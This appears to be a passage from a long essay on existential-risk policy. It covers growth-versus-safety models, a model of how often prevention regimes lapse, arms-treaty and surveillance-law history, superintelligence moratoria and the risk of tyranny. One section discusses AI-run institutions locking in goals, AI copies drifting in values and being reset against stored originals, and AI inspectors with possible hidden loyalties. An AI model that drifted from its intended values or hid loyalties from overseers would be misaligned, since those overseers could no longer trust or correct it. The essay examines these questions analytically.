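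The simulation gives a plausible account of how risk might fall for several centuries, but its 65% chance of surviving forever depends on growth that probably can't happen. To reach a hazard of one in a million a year, possible consumption would have to grow to more than ten quadrillion times today's level. Thorstad, discussing a different model, calculates that growth of 2.1% a year would raise average world income from $12,000 to more than $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries. He says no economist expects exponential growth to continue indefinitely.

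### When developing technology is the danger

The main model covers only state risk. For transition risk, such as the danger of an experiment going wrong, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of development raised to the power ζ.

If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the risk each year but halves the number of years, so the total risk doesn't change. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when people run them at the same time, so going slower is safer. If ζ is below 1, going faster is safer. These results assume that safety measures stay the same.

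Stopping development altogether removes this kind of danger. The economist Charles Jones compares development to Russian roulette, in which each proportional advance carries the same risk at any speed. He finds that society should stop at some level of technology when γ is above 1. Suppose γ were 1.5, each doubling of technology carried a 3.4% risk of catastrophe, and safety measures were impossible. By Jones's formula, society should then stop once people could consume about 13 times as much as today.

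The regime could then be much simpler. Once development stopped, society would need only a ban on restarting it, and not even that if there were nothing left to discover. But if development continues at a steady pace, the risk follows the same Kuznets curve as before, and society again has to keep tightening its precautions.

These precautions can favour faster development. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects people from ten experiments about as well as from one, so society gets more protection for the same money if the experiments happen together. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because every laboratory needs its own. The paper concludes that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous.

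In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the danger from development can limit how high the safest growth rate is. But that rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

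### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad was criticising an earlier model, from a 2020 draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. It divided the economy into a sector that made consumer goods and one that made safety. Risk rose with the output of consumer goods and fell with the output of safety. Even then, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research soon became less productive.

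Thorstad objects that this argument fits climate change, where consumption causes the harm, but not the dangers that worry most people who think existential risk is high. Engineered pathogens and rogue AI become more dangerous because technology improves, however much people consume. He also doubts that moving workers into safety work would always increase safety. No amount of extra labour can deflect a large asteroid with today's technology, and research into deflection has dangers of its own.

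Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe the new model withstands his criticism. They have a good case on the main point, because technology raises the hazard directly in the new model. His doubt about buying safety is harder to answer, because the model still assumes that sacrifices work well enough for β to exceed α, and that the hazard would reach zero if people gave up everything.

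It is far from obvious that richer societies can keep buying more safety from easy-destruction technology. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, banning a dangerous factory wouldn't help much, since the ingredients are everywhere. Societies would have to spend their money on surveillance or a working defence. If neither could keep improving, α would in effect catch up with β, and no amount of wealth would save civilisation. Wealth also can't help much if the danger arrives in a single jump, with no time to spend it.

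Thorstad's other main objection is that real governments don't behave like the planner. Safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because of the effects on future generations. Thorstad also cites short election cycles and ordinary errors of judgement as reasons governments fall short.

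The model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose 20 equal countries each control a twentieth of the danger and count only the harm to their own people. With the simulation's parameters, they would start giving up consumption for safety around year 210, instead of year 100 under a single planner. The hazard would peak at about 1.6% a year, nine times higher than under the planner, and civilisation's chance of lasting forever would drop from 65% to about 2%. The hazard would still follow a Kuznets curve, eventually falling at the same 0.4% a year, because each country would also get richer and want more safety.

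Rivalry between countries could be more dangerous than selfishness. In a 2019 online discussion of the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that countries may develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Getting richer doesn't remove that fear, and a rich country might even spend its extra wealth on more dangerous weapons, in which case growth would increase the hazard.

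Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology, so that *x* falls in proportion to 1/*t*². If technology grows as the square root of time, the hazard falls quickly enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting forever, but that chance is zero if technology grows as time to the power of 1.5. Faster growth therefore helps only if policy responds to it. They think a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to make slower growth safer, and they call for more research on how governments actually regulate dangerous technologies. They also stress that their argument supports strict regulation, because growth lowers risk in the model mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

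### Whether danger makes people less willing to pay

Patience has a larger effect than wealth in this model. With the simulation's parameters, doubling the level of technology would eventually lower the hazard by about 13%, while halving the planner's discount rate would lower it by about 43%. Anything that made people less patient could therefore cancel much of the benefit of growth.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people discount the future more when extinction is more likely, partly because they are less likely to live to see it. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts for the risk of extinction just as they do for the risk of their own death. But parents who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children. If each death is matched by a birth and people care about their descendants as much as themselves,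 they don't discount for ordinary mortality at all. They still discount for the risk of extinction, because extinction would kill their descendants too.

Suppose a project would pay off in a hundred years. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, there is a 90% chance that anyone will be alive to benefit. At 1% a year the chance is only 37%, so the project is worth less than half as much. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it. They suggest that this helps to explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes, although they also think people often dismiss the risk because such a catastrophe has never happened before. The incentive depends on how large people *believe* the risk to be.

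They make one exception, for measures that people believe would lower the risk of extinction. This exception is large, because lowering that risk is the whole purpose of a safety measure. Suppose well-being is constant and people discount it by 2% a year on top of the extinction risk. If that risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the value of the future falls from about 48 years of present well-being to about 33, a loss of nearly a third. But at the higher risk, cutting this year's risk by a tenth prevents ten times as much danger, so the cut is worth about seven times as much.

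The paradox is therefore much stronger for projects that take a long time to work than for measures that reduce the danger at once. A society that came to believe it was in great danger might readily pay for police and surveillance but lose interest in research that would take a century to produce a defence, even though that research would be the most likely way to make the policing unnecessary.

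## How long a prevention regime can last

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes that safety measures never lapse, but real governments lose wars, change policy and run out of money. A lapse is a period in which a prevention regime stops working while the dangerous capability still exists. Over long periods, the number and length of lapses can affect the risk of catastrophe far more than how well the regime works between them.

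### A model with lapses

A simple invented model shows why. At any moment civilisation is either protected or exposed. While protected, it faces a small hazard rate *a*, and the regime lapses at rate *L*. While exposed, it faces a larger hazard rate *h*, and people restore the regime at rate *m*. All four rates are constant.

Let *P* be the expected number of years until catastrophe for a protected civilisation, and *E* the same number for an exposed one. A protected civilisation waits 1/(*a* + *L*) years on average before something happens, and the chance that this is a lapse and not a catastrophe is *L*/(*a* + *L*). The same reasoning applies to an exposed one, so

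$$P = \frac{1 + L\,E}{a + L}, \qquad E = \frac{1 + m\,P}{h + m}$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$P = \frac{h + m + L}{a(h + m) + L h}$$

Suppose a regime keeps the risk of catastrophe to one in a million a year while it works, but has a 0.1% chance of lapsing each year, or once a millennium on average. During a lapse, the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year and the chance of restoring the regime is 2% a year. The expected time to catastrophe is then about 3,100 years, compared with a million years if the regime never lapsed.

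Once the regime has lapsed, restoration occurs at twice the rate of catastrophe, so one lapse in three ends in catastrophe. If the regime lapses every thousand years, a fatal lapse begins after about 3,000 years of protection, and the time spent exposed during lapses adds another hundred years. Nearly all the danger comes from the roughly 3% of the time when the regime is not working.

The table changes one input at a time.

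| Change to the example | Expected years to catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 3,090 |
| No risk at all while protected | 3,100 |
| Ten times the risk while protected | 3,010 |
| Lapses ten times rarer | 29,200 |
| Restoration takes 5 years on average, not 50 | 20,700 |
| Restoration takes a month on average | 546,000 |
| Every lapse is fatal at once | 1,000 |

Making the police perfect while they are on duty would give civilisation about nine more years. Making lapses in policing rarer or shorter would help far more. Shortening them may be easier, since a government can prepare to restart a system even if it can't foresee what will stop it. But preparation helps only if civilisation survives long enough to restart the system, and with the 80 attempts a year from the earlier example, it would last only days without police.

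To keep the danger from lapses down to one in a million a year in this example, a permanent regime could lapse only about once every 330,000 years, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. If it lapsed once a millennium, civilisation would have about a 4% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

### How much a temporary regime gains

Suppose the danger also has a 1% chance each year of ending permanently, whether or not the regime is working at the time, so that the average wait is a century. Without a regime, catastrophe and the end of the danger are equally likely to come first, so a civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching safety. With the regime, the chance is about 98%, including the effect of lapses.

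| Average wait until the danger closes | No regime | Regime with lapses | Regime that never lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 83% | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| 100 years | 50% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 years | 9% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 24% | 99% |
| Forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regime that would almost certainly fail over 10,000 years can still work very well for one century, with only a 9% chance of lapsing before the danger ends. The lapse rate matters little if defences are expected within a few decades, but more than almost anything else if they are expected to take 10,000 years.

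These results depend on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The first is that an exposed civilisation faces a hazard of only 1% a year. If every lapse were immediately fatal, the chance of reaching safety after an average wait of a century would fall from 98% to 91%. But the chance without any regime would fall to practically nothing, so a temporary regime would be worth even more.

The assumption of a constant lapse rate is harder to defend. Institutions may learn from their failures, which would lower the rate. If it began at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the regime would have about a 95% chance of never suffering a fatal lapse, however long it had to last. This is possible because, as in the survival formula, a falling hazard can have a finite total. But institutions also decay. Officials who have never seen an attack may stop believing that one could happen, in which case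 the lapse rate would rise as the regime succeeded.

The model also assumes that the regime doesn't delay the defence, but it might. A government afraid of engineered pathogens could easily restrict the research that would lead to a broad vaccine. Suppose the danger has a 1% chance of ending each year during a lapse, but only a 0.1% chance while the regime is working. The chance of reaching safety is then 83% instead of 98%, which is still much better than having no regime. If the regime blocked all progress on defences, the chance would be 50%, within a fraction of a percentage point of the chance without a regime, and the regime would only have delayed the risk by about a thousand years.

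Finally, the model has one worldwide regime that is either on or off, whereas a real regime could fail in one country and hold everywhere else. A lapse in one country could be as bad as a worldwide one if the threat is a pathogen that spreads across borders, though it would be less dangerous if the threat is bombs that can each destroy a city.

### Weapons treaties

No government has had to run a regime against an easy-destruction technology, so there is no direct evidence of how often such a regime would lapse. The closest available evidence comes from treaties on weapons of mass destruction and from government surveillance powers adopted against terrorism.

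The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members to acquire them. West Germany and Italy, among others, were reluctant to give up the option of acquiring them forever, so the founders could not have made the treaty permanent at the start. Instead, they provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it for a fixed time or indefinitely. By 1995 countries had got used to the treaty, and its members extended it indefinitely, without a vote.

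Although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is indefinite, any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq remained a member but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

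The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force, but its members struggle to agree about it. Their five-yearly review conference broke down in May 2026 over Iran. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. That same month, Iran's parliament was debating whether to leave the treaty, according to *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026).

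The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had several failures in 56 years, but it has still done far better than most people expected when it began. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason, since alliances and the difficulty of making plutonium also held countries back. This record was good enough for ordinary nuclear weapons, but a regime for a technology that let one defector kill everyone would be inadequate if it failed even once, as the treaty did with North Korea.

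The Biological Weapons Convention has had unlimited duration from the start and has been in force since 1975, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, responded to the ban by secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

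The treaty has been continuously in force for more than fifty years, but its ban failed in one of the two most powerful countries in the world for about the first 17 of them. Outsiders could not be sure of this until a senior scientist defected in 1989. This matters for the model because people can restore a regime only after they notice that it has lapsed, so hidden lapses will tend to be long.

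New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It came into force in 2011 for a fixed term of ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, which the two governments used. The treaty had been failing for some time before it expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

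Lewis and Stein (2026) observe in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the treaty's expiry left the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. They mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the old limits while they worked out a new agreement, and no negotiations were under way in December. When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010, without tangible results.

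New START ended because its term ran out and the governments had not agreed on a replacement, even though the weapons were still dangerous. Its end did not bring nuclear war. Deterrence, early-warning systems and ordinary caution continued without it. The end of a treaty is therefore a lapse in the model's sense only if the treaty was providing most of the protection. For a weapon that someone who can't be deterred could make at home, much less protection would remain after a treaty ended.

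### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox had a test for when to stop, which none of these treaties has. Independent commissions certified a country as free of the disease only after at least two years of active searching had found no cases. Once every country had passed, routine vaccination became pointless but still carried a risk, since the vaccine killed about one or two of every million people who received it for the first time.

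Against natural disease, smallpox vaccination was a perfect transitional regime, because people maintained it until the danger had gone and then stopped. But they decided to stop based on whether the virus was circulating, and the capability to cause an outbreak never disappeared. One American and one Russian laboratory hold official stocks, and the World Health Organization's members have repeatedly put off destroying them. Former Soviet officials have said that their programme produced smallpox as a weapon by the ton while the rest of the world was giving up vaccination. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt the related horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, so destroying the last vials of smallpox would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone.

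The test was correct about natural smallpox, but it became less reliable as technology changed, while the population's immunity declined. Several governments have since bought large stocks of vaccine, which is much cheaper and safer than vaccinating everyone and resembles Bostrom's proposal to keep capacity on standby. But protection now depends on noticing an outbreak quickly and on governments continuing to replace vaccine for a disease that nobody has caught naturally since 1977.

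### Temporary surveillance powers

Governments often introduce surveillance as a temporary measure and then keep it. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. It renewed or replaced the temporary law for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent one in 2000.

Section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Congress passed it in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, and every renewal set a new one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The renewals made the temporary power continuous in practice for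 almost 18 years.

The law's last long renewal ran out in April 2026. Congress passed a ten-day extension, as the Miami Herald reported, and later postponed the expiry to 12 June, but could not agree on anything longer, and the law lapsed. Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (2026) describes this as the first lapse in the law's history and attributes it to a dispute over privacy and over who should lead the spy agencies. Critics wanted investigators to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that many Democrats also withdrew their support when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from a mortgage agency, to lead the intelligence services temporarily.

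The repeal did not stop the collection. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and companies must still obey them. The court reportedly approved a one-year order in March, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Congress could restore the old power before then, with or without another end date.

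In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to do so. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that some legislators hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but that this was still undecided on 18 November. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it so late without a proper debate.

Civil libertarians often say that temporary powers never end, and the first 18 years of Section 702 support them. But the law lapsed in June 2026 because legislators disagreed about searches and about an appointment. Foreign threats had not disappeared, and few of the people who blocked the renewal argued that they had. A security power can thus outlive the emergency that justified it or lapse while people still need it, because its survival does not depend closely on the danger.

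The old court orders give Congress about nine months after the repeal to restore the regime before anyone is, in the model's terms, exposed. If a system of preventive policing kept running for that long after its legal authority ended, a legislature could argue at length without creating a lapse. The drawback is that the public could not switch the system off quickly.

Oversight of a surveillance power can also tighten while the power stays in force. FBI searches of the Section 702 data for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress and the bureau changed the rules. This is modest evidence that a long-lasting surveillance system doesn't have to become steadily more intrusive.

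### What the record suggests about the lapse rate

The two indefinite treaties and the two fixed-term arrangements have been in force for a combined total of about 141 years. Two of the four ended, giving a lapse rate of about 1.4% a year. At that rate, with everything else in the model unchanged, the expected time to catastrophe falls from 3,100 years to about 310. If the danger ends after a century on average, the chance of reaching safety is 79%. Counting North Korea's withdrawal and the Soviet programme as lapses too would double the rate and lower that chance to 71%.

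These figures are very rough because they rest on only four cases, two of which were included partly because they ended this year. Governments would presumably try much harder to preserve a regime if they believed that a lapse could kill everyone. Many past failures may have happened because nobody expected them to be fatal, but the Soviet leaders built biological weapons knowing what such weapons could do.

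Nothing in the historical record suggests that governments can achieve a lapse rate of one in a thousand years, let alone one in 330,000. The record is compatible with a regime that lasts several decades, perhaps with interruptions, and a 79% chance of survival is much better than 50%. An advocate of permanent prevention needs some reason to think future institutions will be far more durable than any in the past.

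### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

Several writers think that advanced AI could supply that durability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the intellectual work people do) would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this outcome lock-in, meaning that an institution or set of values becomes extremely hard to change.

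Past institutions changed for several reasons. Rulers grew old and died, and their successors wanted different things. Foreign powers invaded, subordinates rebelled, and new technologies and social changes favoured people with other values. An institution run by AI might avoid most of these causes of change. Its staff would not age, and they could be copies of systems whose loyalty the founders had already tested.

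The institution would not lose its goals over time either, because computers can store information with error correction. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy of its founding instructions, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of destruction per year. If the survivors replace the lost copies at the end of every year, the instructions disappear only if all ten sites fail in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. The founders could also preserve whole AI systems that understood what they had meant, and later systems could consult them about hard cases, so the founders would not have to foresee every question in writing.

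A prevention regime can fail even with its instructions intact if the systems that carry them out change. People's values seem to be spread through their habits and intuitions, and new experiences shift those values. If AI systems are similar, a copy that has worked for a thousand years may no longer share the original's values. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the institution could check its working systems against stored originals and reset any that had drifted. This would probably catch a gradual change in one system, but not a flaw in the originals, which every reset would restore.

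The last requirement is protection from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution would be secure if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Once it had no serious rival, the main remaining threat would be natural disasters, which it could survive by spreading out.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once technology matured, and that better forecasting would make rulers less likely to lose control by mistake. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever held them could keep them indefinitely.

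This last idea is in some tension with the case for permanent prevention, so the two arguments for permanence can't simply be added together. Power is most stable where defence is easy, but a world that can easily defend itself has less need of the regime. Bostrom's argument applies where destruction has a lasting advantage, and there the regime itself would be easier to attack. Both arguments could still hold if planets were safe from each other while the inhabitants of each one remained in danger from their neighbours, or if perfect surveillance protected its own machinery along with everyone else.

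Shulman's suggestion that AI police could enforce weapons treaties for billions of years is a special case of the same argument. It is easier in one way, because the institution would only have to recognise and stop a limited set of acts, not govern everything. AI enforcement might also fix the weakness that ruined the biological weapons ban in the Soviet Union, because countries that refuse foreign inspectors might accept an AI inspector that could report violations and nothing else. Each side would first have to be satisfied that the inspector had no hidden loyalty to the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman also discussed how hard it could be to prevent coups once the army and the police depend on AI. The regime would not necessarily lapse after a coup, since the new rulers might keep the weapons ban, but it would be controlled by people nobody had chosen.

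In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that people might found international institutions that reduce existential risk for several centuries, but he doubts that institutions founded today will "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence". The history of human institutions strongly supports his doubt. The Catholic Church, one of the oldest, has lasted only about 2,000 years and has changed many of its positions in that time. But Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. His doubt about human institutions therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the claim made by Finnveden and colleagues, which is about institutions not made up of people.

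His doubt also does little to weaken the transitional view, because the several centuries he grants are enough for a regime that only needs to last until defences arrive.

The argument for AI permanence shows at most that very long-lived institutions are feasible, and much of it is still conjecture. The writer Holden Karnofsky relies on the possibility of lock-in for his claim that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he could cite only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but nobody has been able to test its main claim.

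Even a civilisation that had built a prevention regime would find it difficult to test how reliably it would last. A thousand years without a lapse would rule out only lapse rates above about 0.3% a year, at 95% confidence. If an AI system ran the regime, engineers could run copies of it through millions of simulated years. This would give good evidence about the kinds of trouble they had thought to simulate, but most of the lapses that would worry a sensible designer come from trouble nobody had anticipated.

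Regimes can also end for political reasons. New START and Section 702 ended because people with the authority to continue them chose not to, or could not agree on how, rather than because officials forgot their purpose or the machinery broke down. Tireless AI inspectors would have made no difference. To bring the lapse rate close to zero, the founders would have to take away later governments' power to end the regime, and whether anyone should want that is a separate question from whether it can be done.

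### When a treaty on superintelligence would end

The same choice arises in current proposals to stop people from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Supporters mostly describe the ban as temporary, but they are less clear about what would end it.

Some proposals set a fixed term. Buterin's proposed cut in computing power would last a year or two. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build stable international institutions and scientists learn how to make AI safe. A fixed term is easy to understand, and it may reassure governments that would never commit permanently, as the 25-year term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

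The weakness of a 20-year term is that the danger may outlast it. In the two-state model, with a 1% chance each year that the danger ends, the chance that it ends within 20 years is only 18%. If nobody renewed the regime after 20 years, the overall chance of reaching safety would be about 59%, compared with 98% for a regime that continued until the danger ended. A 20-year term makes much more sense for someone who expects a decade or two of hard work to solve the technical problem, or who sees the end date as a time to decide again whether to continue the regime.

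Other proposals would instead last until a condition is met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that would restrict large training runs, the chips they need and some kinds of research until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, has discussed an international agreement and the lessons of past restraint over nuclear power, chemical weapons and the genetic modification of embryos.

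Tying the end of a ban to safety is the right idea, since the expired arms treaty and the surveillance law had no such link. But officials could not yet apply either condition as a test. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, who would ask them or what evidence should persuade them. Smallpox commissioners could look for cases and count the months since the last one, but nobody can observe whether superintelligence is safe while the treaty prevents anyone from building it. The judgement would have to depend on theory, on weaker systems and on how accurate past predictions about those systems had been.

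A society could end the regime too early or too late. If one declaration of safety in ten were mistaken, and nobody restored the regime afterwards, the chance of reaching safety in the model would fall from 98% to about 93%. That is a tolerable risk to take in order to be able to end the regime at all. The model would not capture the opposite error, refusing to accept that the danger has passed, because that error reduces freedom and progress but not the chance of survival. This error would be more likely if ending the regime required near-unanimity, or if the decision belonged to an agency whose staff would lose their jobs when the regime ended.

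A third position sets no end date. In a 2023 article in *Time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He meant that nobody could say when humanity would be ready to build such systems, not that it should never build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are indefinite in the same sense, and they are the two arrangements in the record still in force.

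An indefinite ban on superintelligence would probably be harder to maintain than either, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power. A limit on chips or training runs that was safe in one decade could be too loose in the next. The enforcers would have to keep lowering the limit or suppress research on better algorithms, and each tightening would give governments a new reason to argue over whether to continue the ban.

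## Whether lasting security would fix the future in place

A prevention regime would rarely lapse if no rival could defeat it, no country could leave it and no later government could repeal it. The same features would make its mistakes very hard to undo. If its rulers turned out to be cruel or wrong, nobody outside could remove them and the people inside could do very little.

Treaties and surveillance laws have lapsed at about 1.4% a year. A tyranny that was equally likely to end each year would last about 70 years on average, roughly as long as Soviet rule in Russia. In the earlier example, a permanent regime had to lapse no more than once every 330,000 years. If tyrants took over a regime that durable and were equally hard to dislodge, they would rule for 330,000 years on average.

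### Replacing one hazard with another

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone, and Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as one. In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that three-quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime. He still thinks an eternity of such rule might be worse than extinction.

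A regime that prevents extinction could therefore cause an existential catastrophe of its own. Suppose a regime has a 0.05% chance each year of turning into an irreversible tyranny. The table compares a constant risk with one that halves every century.

| Years in force | Chance of permanent tyranny, constant risk | Chance if the risk halves every century |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 4% |
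| 1,000 | 39% | 7% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 7% |

As with the risk of attack, this risk only has to stay small until the danger ends if the regime is transitional, but it has to fall quickly towards zero if the regime is permanent.

The last column below adds tyranny to the model with lapses, in which an exposed civilisation faces a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. The constant 0.05% risk of tyranny applies while the regime is working.

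| Average wait until the danger closes | Chance of reaching safety with no regime | With a regime that sometimes lapses | With the same regime and the risk of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 83% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 100 years | 50% | 98% | 93% |
| 1,000 years | 9% | 76% | 56% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 24% | 11% |

The regime still beats having no regime in every row, because a 0.05% risk of tyranny is much smaller than a 1% risk of catastrophe. The answer changes if attacks are rarely fatal. The sceptics might have in mind a yearly risk of one in 100,000. Civilisation would then have a 99.9% chance of getting through an average wait of a century with no regime and about a 95% chance with one, which would make the regime some fifty times as dangerous as the attacks it was meant to prevent.

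Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction should give tyranny extra weight. In the row for 100 years, the regime leaves a 4.5% chance of tyranny and a 2% chance of extinction, compared with a 50% chance of extinction without it. The regime would still be the better choice unless permanent tyranny were more than about nine times as bad as a free future would be good.

### Why past tyrannies ended

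Hitler's rule lasted 12 years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin and Mao died. In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. His chapter makes a good case that accident was a large part of the reason.

He argues that the main weakness of these regimes was succession. They softened or collapsed when new leaders no longer believed in the system enough to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it. Many of these leaders had lost faith because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it would learn and grow more slowly than its neighbours, until they could remove it at little risk to themselves.

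A world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials could not visit a better country, and no rival could overtake it. It could stagnate safely, and doing so might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid the changes that threaten us". Bostrom similarly warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", since the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

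Caplan worries less about surveillance. Totalitarian states controlled the public well enough without Orwell's two-way televisions, and after Stalin they did it by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. But they couldn't detect doubt among their own senior officials. This suggests that global governance is the more dangerous half of Bostrom's proposal. However, the High-tech Panopticon would record officials as well. Bostrom wants them closely monitored as a check on abuse, but a tyrant could also use the monitoring to find wavering colleagues. Caplan thinks brain scans, genetic screening or much longer lives for leaders might also solve the succession problem.

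He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years, and then lasts at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. Spread evenly over the thousand years, 25% is about 0.03% a year. If a single world government existed for only 600 of those years, the risk while it existed would be close to the 0.05% a year in the illustration. He says himself that these are guesses, and they cover regimes that last at least a thousand years, not necessarily forever. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* roughly estimates the risk at below 1% over about the next century. That figure is low partly because other countries are expected to resist, which they could not do under a regime that had no rivals.

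Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger is what it might become once no free country is left outside it. He responded similarly to the writer Robert Wright, who had asked whether people would rather give up control of their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or control of their lives. Caplan called this best-case thinking, because the world might give up a great deal for a small gain in safety.

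He accepts that if humanity is doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he doubts that such claims are usually true. On Econlib (2008) he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism. So he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely it is that humanity needs such drastic action to survive.

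### Lock-in without a tyrant

The future could also become fixed without anyone like Stalin. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes could easily go one way or another and then shape the future for about as long as civilisation lasts. He finds "lock-in" an awkward name for this because it suggests that nobody could change course, while in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could do so at any time but never do.

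MacAskill also describes how a short hold on power could become a very long one. If the leaders of a world government can probably stay in charge for ten years, they could use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To add some invented numbers, if each step had a 10% chance of failing, the leaders would have a 35% chance of completing ten steps, by which time they would have ruled for over 10,000 years. If they instead had to win a new ten-year term each time, with the same chance of failure, they would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

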